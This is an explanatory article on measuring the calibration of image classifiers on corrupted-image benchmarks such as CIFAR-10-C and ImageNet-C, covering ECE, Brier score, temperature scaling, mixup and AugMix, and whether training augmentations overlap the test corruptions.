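# Data augmentation, calibration on corrupted images, and the overlap objection

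## How is the calibration of an image classifier measured on corrupted images?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of classes and gives each class a probability. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the classifier is right. It tends to get worse when images differ from those used in training, for instance because of noise, blur or fog. Since 2019, researchers have measured this effect mostly on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two collections of artificially distorted images. Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the training images (rotated, recoloured or blended ones), can improve calibration scores on both collections. Mixup and AugMix are two well-known augmentation methods. Critics object that some of the training alterations resemble the test distortions, so part of the improvement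 may not extend to distortions that look different.

### Confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition of calibration, which is that among 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct, and the same should hold at every other confidence level. A classifier is overconfident if it is right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident if it is right more often. The difference matters when people use the confidence to make decisions. If a hospital sends only low-confidence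 scans to a doctor, an overconfident classifier leaves mistakes unchecked, while an underconfident one only wastes the doctor's time.

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were mostly overconfident, even on ordinary test images. They compared a small five-layer network from the 1990s with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. They suggest, without claiming to have proved the cause, that this happens because the training loss falls as a network gives the correct class a higher probability. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence, and it does so beyond what the network's accuracy on new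 images justifies.

### The construction of CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. ImageNet has about 1.2 million larger images in 1,000 classes. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made corrupted versions of both datasets by applying 15 distortion programs from four families to the clean data, meaning the ordinary test images for CIFAR-10 and the validation images for ImageNet.

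| Family | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a camera that moves quickly or rushes towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, local stretching, enlargement of a low-resolution image, lossy compression |

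Each of the 15 corruption programs runs at five severities, from a barely visible distortion to one that leaves the image nearly unrecognizable, which produces 75 altered copies of the test set. In CIFAR-10-C, every copy contains all 10,000 test images with their original labels, for a total of 750,000 images. Some programs are randomized, so that, for example, no two images get the same fog. Since the subjects and labels stay the same, any difference between the clean and corrupted scores is due only to the distortion. In ImageNet-C, though, the images are stored as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG compression.

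Hendrycks and Dietterich provided four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for researchers who want to tune a method without using the other 15. Many papers test on them anyway. The survey *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) counts 19 corruptions for the CIFAR sets and 15 for ImageNet-C, and the CIFAR-10-C evaluation in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) also averages over 19. Two papers that report CIFAR-10-C results may therefore have averaged over different sets of corruptions.

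For accuracy, the basic figure is the corruption error, the share of corrupted images that a model misclassifies. On ImageNet-C researchers usually normalize it, because some corruptions are harder than others. They add up a model's error rates $E_{s,c}$ for corruption $c$ over the five severities $s$, and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

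The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average, over the 15 corruptions, of a model's error relative to AlexNet's. A standard 50-layer network had an error of 23.9% on clean ImageNet images and an mCE of 76.7%, so it made roughly three quarters as many mistakes on corrupted images as AlexNet. Neither measure uses the model's confidence, so a model could halve its mCE and still be as badly calibrated as before.

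Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the benchmark's test corruptions, and to state it clearly if they did. They wanted to measure how classifiers cope with corruptions that are new to them, as people do without effort when a new photo filter appears. Earlier experiments had found that fine-tuning a network on one kind of blur was not enough to make it robust to other blurs. A network trained on the test corruptions can therefore do well on them but gain little robustness to others, and its score would then overstate its robustness. The rule does allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with the customary cropping and mirroring. It doesn't specify how similar a permitted distortion may be to the 15 test corruptions, and uniform noise looks a good deal like Gaussian noise, which is one of them.

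### ECE, RMS calibration error and the Brier score

Confidence is a continuous number, and a test set will hardly ever contain two predictions at exactly 0.8137. To compare confidence with accuracy, researchers sort the $n$ predictions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence. For each group they compute the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, and the share of correct predictions, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size:

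$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The RMS calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end, so that large gaps count for more:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Take an invented classifier that makes 1,000 predictions on blurred images, in three groups.

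| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.15 (overconfident) |
| 300 | 0.70 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.05 (overconfident) |
| 200 | 0.40 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.05 (underconfident) |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10. The RMS calibration error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.0225 + 0.3 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.0025, or about 0.112. Comparing only average confidence (76.5%) with average accuracy (68.5%) gives a gap of 0.08, which understates the miscalibration because the underconfidence in the last group cancels some of the overconfidence in the first two.

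ECE depends on how predictions are grouped, and there is no agreed way to group them. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width on the confidence scale. *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) put 100 predictions in each group. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) used 10 groups for CIFAR-10-C and 30 for ImageNet-C. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) points out that ECE estimates can also be strongly biased. For these reasons, it is safer to compare ECE values within one paper than between papers.

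A deeper weakness of ECE is that a classifier can get a perfect score without using the image. Suppose it gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 0.1 and picks one at random. Its confidence is always 10%, and it is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is zero on both clean and corrupted images. A classifier with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy has a worse ECE, 0.05. Yet the random classifier's confidence is useless, since it is the same for every image. This matters particularly on corrupted data, where accuracy can fall a long way at the highest severities and a method may look better calibrated simply because it makes the network less confident about everything.

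The Brier score guards against this. It is the mean squared distance between the whole list of predicted probabilities and the true label, where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct class of image $i$ and 0 for the others:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\,(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

The Brier score runs from 0 for perfect predictions to 2 for complete certainty in wrong ones, and does not require grouping the predictions. The guesser scores 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90. The classifier with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy scores about 0.19 if it spreads the remaining 5% evenly over the other nine classes, so it now ranks ahead of the guesser, as it should. Statisticians split the Brier score into a calibration term and a term for how well the predictions tell cases apart (plus a constant that depends only on the labels), and the guesser gets no credit for the second. However, a single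 Brier score does not show which of the two terms has improved.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues describe a variant of the Brier score that can mislead, because it uses only the confidence and whether the prediction was right. It equals the squared RMS calibration error plus the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the groups. For the blurred-image example this gives 0.0125 + 0.198 = 0.210. The random guesser gets a better score, 0.09, because its confidence is always low and it is usually wrong. Only the version of the Brier score that covers all the classes shows how poor the guesser is.

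### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to repair a miscalibrated network, and it doesn't change the network's weights. It divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. Engineers choose the $T$ that makes the correct labels of some held-out images as probable as possible. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it, but the order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted class of each image doesn't change.

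With logits of 4, 2 and 0, for example, the top class has a probability of 0.87. At $T = 2$ the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probability drops to 0.67. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting $T$ alone was often enough to calibrate a network. It cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 5.48% to 1.86% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet. On the image datasets it generally did as well as or better than methods with many more parameters. But they assumed that the held-out images and the test images come from the same distribution, and corruption benchmarks are designed to break that assumption.

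### The 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large test of calibration on corrupted images. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, using only random flips and crops as augmentation. They measured accuracy, ECE and Brier score on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, made by applying the usual 15 corruptions and Gaussian blur at five severities each. Ideally, confidence would fall as much as accuracy, so that a user could tell from the network's output that the images had become harder to classify.

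They compared the plain network with several methods for getting better probabilities. One was temperature scaling, fitted on clean data. Another was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten networks that differ only in their random starting point. A third was dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and averages over many runs. They also tried variational inference, a Bayesian method that learns a range of values for each weight, and versions of these methods that need less computation and change only the last layer.

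Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as corruption severity rose. The spread of ECE over the 80 corrupted test sets shows roughly how large the effect was.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
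| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On the worst quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the plain network's confidence and accuracy differed by about 29 points or more. Temperature scaling helped throughout, but while it worked on mild corruptions, it was not enough on severe ones. With scaling, the median calibration error was only 0.049, but the 75th percentile was 0.180.

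A temperature $T$ fitted on clean images can leave a network overconfident on corrupted ones. Suppose a network is 95% confident and 91% accurate on clean images. A $T$ slightly above 1 closes that gap. Heavy noise might then reduce accuracy to 50% while the network, even after scaling, remains 80% confident. The right $T$ for those images would be much larger, and it would be different for fog or milder noise. None of these values can be estimated from clean images alone.

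Ensembles did best overall. Their size does not seem to be the reason, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated on medium and severe corruptions, and five members already gave most of the benefit. The Brier scores agree with the ECE results. At the 75th percentile on CIFAR-10, they were 0.747 for the plain network, 0.670 with temperature scaling and 0.572 for the ensemble. The paper's formula divides by the number of classes, but with ten classes a divided score could not exceed 0.2, so these scores must be undivided and should be compared with the random guesser's 0.90. However, ensembles were also the most accurate on corrupted images, which complicates any claim that they estimate uncertainty better, because ECE is hard to compare between models of different accuracy.

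*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that calibration error on CIFAR-100-C still rises steadily with severity for every method it compares, and that ordinary temperature scaling still does badly under severe noise. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images with simulated disturbances such as cloud. They found that neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could counteract the loss of calibration. A third method roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

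Minderer and colleagues found that the calibration of some architectures from around 2020 worsens much more slowly with corruption severity than that of older networks. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three more recent architectures, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and found the reverse of the older pattern: their ECE on ImageNet-C fell as the corruptions got worse. These networks are underconfident on clean images. Corruption lowers their accuracy faster than their confidence, as in older networks, which cancels some of the initial error. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence on clean images, so it no longer offsets the effect of corruption. At the two highest severities, EVA's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. ECE under corruption can therefore improve because two errors offset each other, which could also happen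 when a training method makes networks less confident.

Most of the studies that followed Ovadia and colleagues addressed the same question with the same test. According to Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, most recent work on calibration under changed conditions relies exclusively on the CIFAR and ImageNet corruption sets, although findings on synthetic distortions do not always hold for realistic ones. The 15 corruptions are a sample meant to represent all the conditions that nobody thought to list, and they can do so only if training has not been geared towards them. When data augmentation improves calibration on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C, the better score could therefore reflect either reliable uncertainty on new inputs or a fit to these 15 distortions.

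## How do mixup and AugMix work, and what gains were reported?

Mixup and AugMix both train a network on blended images. Mixup blends two different pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion. AugMix blends several distorted versions of one picture and keeps that picture's label. Mixup's softened labels directly lower the network's confidence. AugMix doesn't soften labels, so it has to improve calibration in some other way.

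### Mixup

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, wanted to stop large networks from memorizing their training images. Their method takes two random training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and a blending weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. It trains the network on the blend:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j \qquad\qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

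A label here is a list of probabilities, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose $x_i$ is a cat, $x_j$ is a dog and $\lambda$ is 0.7. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The mixed picture looks like a cat with a faint dog showing through, and its label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog.

For an ordinary picture of a cat, the training loss is $-\ln p_{\text{cat}}$, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident that the picture shows a cat. For a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, the loss is $-0.7 \ln p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3 \ln p_{\text{dog}}$, which rises if the network is too confident. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network gives the cat 0.7 and the dog 0.3, but it is 1.39 when the network gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

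The weight $\lambda$ comes from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution, and the engineer chooses $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely. With a small $\alpha$, most weights are close to 0 or 1, so most training images are nearly unblended, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, mixup turns into ordinary training. The larger of the two weights, $\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$, averages 0.75 at $\alpha = 1$ and about 0.84 at $\alpha = 0.4$. The program blends each batch with a shuffled copy of itself, which takes a few lines of code and almost no extra computing time.

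Mixup made networks more accurate. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the error of an 18-layer network fell from 5.6% to 4.2%, and on CIFAR-100 from 25.6% to 21.1%, both with $\alpha = 1$. On ImageNet, the gain for a 50-layer network was 0.2 points after 90 passes through the training set and 1.5 points after 200. Zhang and colleagues got the best ImageNet results with an $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4, and larger values caused underfitting. They found no further gain from blending three or more images, and blending only images of the same class didn't work as well. They think mixup helps because it makes predictions change gradually between training examples, but they did not measure calibration.

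### The calibration of networks trained with mixup

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, were the first to do so. They used four datasets of small images (STL-10, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST), ImageNet and three text datasets. They compared mixup with ordinary training and with two methods that limit confidence without altering the images. The first, label smoothing, moves a small fixed share of each label, here 5% to 10%, from the correct class to the others. The second adds a penalty for confident predictions to the loss. The results for an 18-layer network on clean test images depended heavily on $\alpha$.

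| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.12% | 0.023 | 78.28% | 0.049 |
| Mixup, small $\alpha$ (0.4 and 0.5) | 96.16% | 0.019 | 79.57% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, $\alpha = 1$ | 96.04% | 0.100 | 79.54% | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing | 95.51% | 0.089 | 79.08% | 0.066 |

With a small $\alpha$, mixup improved both accuracy and calibration, though the ECE on CIFAR-10 changed by only 0.004, a slight difference given that ECE depends on how the predictions are grouped. With $\alpha = 1$, the value Zhang and colleagues had used on these datasets, accuracy was almost the same, but the networks were underconfident and their ECE on CIFAR-10 was more than four times that of ordinary training. When Thulasidasan and colleagues varied $\alpha$, overconfidence fell steadily as $\alpha$ increased, and ECE was lowest between about 0.2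 and 0.4. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) also describes mixup's calibration as highly sensitive to $\alpha$. Choosing $\alpha$ for accuracy alone could therefore easily lead to poor calibration.

On ImageNet, mixup gave better calibration than label smoothing for a 101-layer network but not for a 50-layer one. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) quote ECEs of 3.2% with mixup and 1.8% with label smoothing for the 50-layer network.

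Mixup changes both the images and the labels, and either change could explain the better calibration. New blends in every pass make it hard for a network to memorize its training set, and memorization is one source of overconfidence. Softened labels penalize overconfidence directly. To separate the two effects, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the images but gave each blend the full label of the class with the larger share, so an image that was 70% cat was labeled as a cat. Networks trained this way had images as varied as those in full mixup, but they did not get its calibration benefit.

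This experiment is relevant to the overlap objection, which concerns training images that resemble the test corruptions. If mixup's calibration gain comes mainly from its labels, a resemblance between blended and corrupted images can't be the main cause. But the experiment used ordinary test images, so the cause could be different on corrupted ones.

Image variety did seem to have a lasting effect in another experiment, in which Thulasidasan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 passes instead of 200. The loss went to zero early with ordinary training but stayed well above zero with mixup, and the calibration error with mixup showed no upward trend.

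Thulasidasan and colleagues tested mixup on unfamiliar images rather than on CIFAR-10-C. They trained a network on the ten classes of STL-10, then gave it images from other classes and pure Gaussian noise, both of which should get lower confidence than familiar images. They measured the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, where 50% is chance. Mixup raised it from 80.6% to 83.3% for unfamiliar classes and from 73.3% to 95.9% for noise. They also added random perturbations of growing strength to test images. The mixup network's accuracy fell more slowly than the ordinary network's, and its confidence declined at a similar pace. This was the closest they came to a corruption test, and it covered one dataset and one type of network.

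Later variants don't always share mixup's good results. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports an ECE of 20.76% on CIFAR-10-C for NoisyMix, a mixup-based method. Training that also guards against unfavourable changes in the data cut this to 7.77% and changed accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The paper also finds that stronger mixing can greatly increase calibration error. ECE remains a standard measure for such methods. *InstructMixup* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.8% on CIFAR-100, the lowest of the mixup methods it compares, and uses AugMix as a baseline in other tests.

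### AugMix

Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix specifically for corrupted images. Training on one distortion gives little protection against others, so AugMix varies its distortions at random. Applying many distortions in sequence soon ruins an image, so it uses short chains and averages the results.

AugMix's operations come from *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018), which searches for the combination of image operations that gives the best accuracy on held-out images. AugMix picks its operations at random instead. The version in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, has nine operations. Five are geometric: rotation, horizontal and vertical shearing, and horizontal and vertical shifting. The other four change pixel values. Posterizing reduces the number of colour levels, and solarizing inverts the pixels above a brightness threshold. Autocontrast stretches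 the brightness values to fill the full range, and equalizing spreads them evenly over that range.

To make one training image, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Pick one, two or three operations at random, each at a random strength where it has one, and apply them in sequence to the original image. Do this three times, starting from the original each time.
2. Draw three weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ that add up to one. They come from a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters set to 1, which makes every way of dividing the total equally likely.
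3. Add the three distorted images together, pixel by pixel, with these weights.
4. Draw a number $m$ from Beta(1, 1), so that any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and blend the sum with the original image.

If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the three chains of operations, the result is

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $m$ is 0.4. The picture is then 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain. If the three chains respectively tilted a cat to the left, shifted it sideways and posterized it, the picture would show the original cat with three fainter copies over it. On average, the original makes up half of the blend, so the subject usually stays recognizable.

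### The consistency loss

AugMix also changes what the network has to minimize. For each training image $x$, the algorithm makes two AugMix versions independently. The network then predicts class probabilities for all three: $p$ for the original, and $p'$ and $p''$ for the two altered versions. The loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p_y \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{JS}(p;\,p';\,p'')$$

The first part is the ordinary loss for the original image, where $p_y$ is the probability of its correct class. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions differ, multiplied by a fixed weight $\gamma$. To compute it, one takes the average prediction $M$ and measures how far each of the three is from it:

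$$M = \frac{p + p' + p''}{3} \qquad \mathrm{JS} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p''\,\|\,M)}{3}$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M) = \sum_k p_k \ln (p_k / M_k)$, which is zero when $p$ and $M$ are equal and grows as they become more different.

For example, a network that classifies pictures as cats or dogs might give a cat picture a cat probability of 0.9 and its two altered versions 0.8 and 0.4. The average is 0.7 and the divergence is about 0.11. If both altered versions got 0.8, the divergence would fall below 0.01. Training therefore pushes the network to give similar answers for all versions of the same picture. Hendrycks and colleagues found that using one altered version worked less well than using two, and that adding a third helped little.

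AugMix doesn't soften the labels. The first part of the loss uses the original image's full label, and the altered versions enter only through the comparison. Wen and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that AugMix uses only transformations that preserve the label, such as rotating a picture of a cat. The consistency loss doesn't require low confidence either, because it is zero whenever the three predictions are identical, whether they are all 0.99 or all 0.6. But it can lower confidence indirectly. If the network gives a confident prediction for the original and a less confident one for a distorted version, training can reduce the loss by moving the first prediction towards the second.

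### Results on CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on all 15 corruptions. The figures below are averages over the four types. Ordinary training used only flips and crops. Cutout blanks out a random square, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. Adversarial training uses images with small changes computed to mislead the network.

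| Training | Corruption error | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| Cutout | 30.2% | 22.5% |
| CutMix | 30.3% | 19.6% |
| AutoAugment, reduced set of operations | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| Adversarial training | 27.2% | 11.9% |
| Mixup | 23.5% | 11.4% |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 8.5% |

AugMix cut both figures by more than half, giving the best published results at the time. It also lowered the error on clean images slightly, from 5.4% with ordinary training to 5.1%. The improvement on corrupted images held for all four networks and, on the best one, for every corruption at every severity. With the same settings, AugMix reduced the error on CIFAR-100-C from 55.6% to 38.3%.

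RMS calibration error varied more between networks than corruption error did. With ordinary training, the four networks had corruption errors between 26.9% and 30.8%, but their calibration errors ranged from 16.4% to 27.6%. AugMix reduced the calibration errors to between 5.2% and 11.7%. The drop was about 8 points for one network and almost 19 for another, so the average improvement of 14.5 points is a poor guide to how much AugMix would improve calibration in any single network.

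This comparison also includes a CIFAR-10-C result for mixup, which Thulasidasan and colleagues did not report. Mixup cut the RMS calibration error from 23.0% to 11.4%, but it reduced misclassifications much less than AugMix did and made calibration considerably worse on clean images.

### The contribution of each part

AugMix combines random chains, the blending of several chains and the consistency loss. To see what each contributes, Hendrycks and colleagues trained one of the four networks, a 40-layer Wide ResNet, without some of them.

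| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% |
| One random chain and the consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Blended chains without the consistency loss | 13.1% |
| Full AugMix | 11.2% |

Random chains alone removed 9.9 of the 15.7 points. Blending the chains removed another 3.9, and the consistency loss a further 1.9. Adding the consistency loss before blending changes these shares only slightly, to 2.3 points for the loss and 3.5 for blending. The five versions ranked in the same order on CIFAR-100-C.

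So most of the gain in accuracy came from the variety of the training images. AutoAugment, limited to the operations AugMix could use, had an error of 23.9% on the same network, so chains picked at random did much better than a combination chosen by search. One likely reason is that AutoAugment searches for accuracy on clean images, while random picking produces more variety. But when Hendrycks and colleagues combined mixup with AugMix, the error rose from 11.2% to 13.3%. They suspect that the extra blending produced some images that no longer matched their labels.

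The experiment covers only the error rate, so it can't show which part of AugMix improves calibration, or whether calibration improved mainly because the network made fewer mistakes. For mixup, the test with full labels on blended images at least partly answers the first question.

### Results on ImageNet-C

AugMix lowered a 50-layer network's mCE on ImageNet-C from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. The largest improvement was on contrast, where the error relative to AlexNet's fell from 79% to 58%. The next largest was on motion blur, from 84% to 66%, and the smallest was on brightness, from 65% to 58%.

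The AugMix network trained for 180 passes through the data, twice the standard 90, so longer training could explain some of the difference, though probably not much. Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary 50-layer network did no better on clean images after 200 passes than after 90. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained AugMix for 90 passes when they varied its settings, and report that the mCE did not change substantially.

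*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports a lower baseline for this type of network, 76.7% instead of 80.6%, and 65.3% with AugMix. AugMix's advantage is then 11.4 points instead of 12.2, so the choice of baseline hardly affects it. The paper also introduced DeepAugment, which trains on images distorted by passing them through an image-processing network whose weights and internal signals have been randomly disturbed. DeepAugment reached 60.4% alone and 53.6% with AugMix.

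Calibration on ImageNet-C improved too. With ensembles and AugMix, the RMS calibration error stayed nearly level as the corruptions became more severe, even though the networks made more mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues also report better Brier scores, but the variant they describe ignores the other classes and is potentially misleading.

### The excluded operations

Hendrycks and colleagues aimed to choose training operations so that these and the ImageNet-C test corruptions "are disjoint". They removed five of AutoAugment's 16 operations (contrast, color, brightness, sharpness and Cutout) because these might overlap with the test corruptions, and they used no operation that adds noise or blur.

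Hendrycks and colleagues applied the same rule to competing methods, so they used a reduced set of operations in AutoAugment. They also modified Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to a random square of the image (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019, *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*). Because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, they replaced it with uniform noise. The modified method reached an mCE of 74.3%.

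The rule excludes particular operations, but an allowed operation can still have effects similar to those of a test corruption. For example, AugMix still uses autocontrast and equalizing, which both change an image's contrast. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues had already noticed this problem when they combined Patch Gaussian with AutoAugment. They left out the contrast operation and a standard colour adjustment because both occur in the benchmark, but called the procedure imperfect, since some of the many remaining operations could still be correlated with the corruptions.

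PyTorch's version of AugMix includes brightness, color, contrast and sharpness operations by default, although Hendrycks and colleagues ruled them out. The ImageNet-C score of a network trained with those defaults is therefore not directly comparable with theirs. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.algorithms.augmix.augmix* offers a "safe" set that leaves out operations found in the ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C test sets. PyTorch's AugMix function also produces only the blended images, so users have to add the consistency loss themselves.

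## Does mixup improve uncertainty estimates or only lower confidence?

Mixup's softened labels make a network less confident about all images, easy or hard. This brings an overconfident network's confidence closer to its accuracy, but makes a well-calibrated network underconfident. Ordinary networks are usually far more overconfident on corrupted images than on clean ones, so mixup could score well for calibration on CIFAR-10-C without helping the network distinguish hard images from easy ones.

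If a network's average confidence were exactly right on clean images and 20 points too high on corrupted ones, subtracting 10 points from its confidence on every image would leave the average 10 points too low on clean images and 10 points too high on corrupted ones.

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence before | Gap before | Confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 90% | 0 | 80% | 10 (underconfident) |
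| Corrupted | 60% | 80% | 20 (overconfident) | 70% | 10 (overconfident) |

The gap on corrupted images has halved, although the network makes the same predictions as before and ranks the images by certainty in the same order. Researchers who tested only on corrupted images would see a large gain in calibration. If they tested on equal numbers of clean and corrupted images, they would find an average gap of 10 points, the same as before.

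### Clean and corrupted scores in the AugMix experiments

In their comparison of AugMix with other methods, Hendrycks and colleagues also measured the RMS calibration error on clean images.

| Training | Clean CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| CutMix | 4.2% | 19.6% |
| Mixup | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| AugMix | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Mixup halved the calibration error on corrupted images and more than doubled it on clean ones. With mixup, all four networks were worse calibrated on clean images than on corrupted ones, the reverse of the pattern with ordinary training. RMS error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the likely explanation is that mixup left the networks underconfident on clean images and corruption offset some of this, as it did for the recent architectures that Hekler and colleagues tested.

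CutMix also blends labels, in proportion to the area of the pasted piece. It did no worse than ordinary training on clean images, but it helped much less than mixup on corrupted ones. AugMix, which doesn't change the labels, beat ordinary training on both.

### A statistical model of mixup

In *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021) proved that mixup can either help or hurt, depending on how much data there is for each parameter. Their simplest model has two classes, labeled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Each class is a round cloud of points in $p$ dimensions with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. One cloud is centred on $\theta^*$ and the other on $-\theta^*$. The classifier estimates the centre from $n$ training examples by averaging $y_i x_i$, which gives $\hat\theta$. Its probability for class 1 is

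$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\hat\theta^\top x/\sigma^2}}$$

Some setting of mixup lowers the ECE when $p$ is comparable to $n$, but any fixed setting raises it when $p$ is very small compared with $n$.

Their formulas also show what mixup does to this classifier. If one averages over all pairs of training examples, and the two classes are equally common, the cross terms nearly cancel and leave

$$\hat\theta_{\text{mix}} \approx \frac{\alpha+1}{2\alpha+1}\,\hat\theta$$

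At $\alpha = 1$ the factor is 2/3. Multiplying $\hat\theta$ by 2/3 has the same effect as temperature scaling with $T = 1.5$, so temperature scaling can reproduce everything mixup does in this model.

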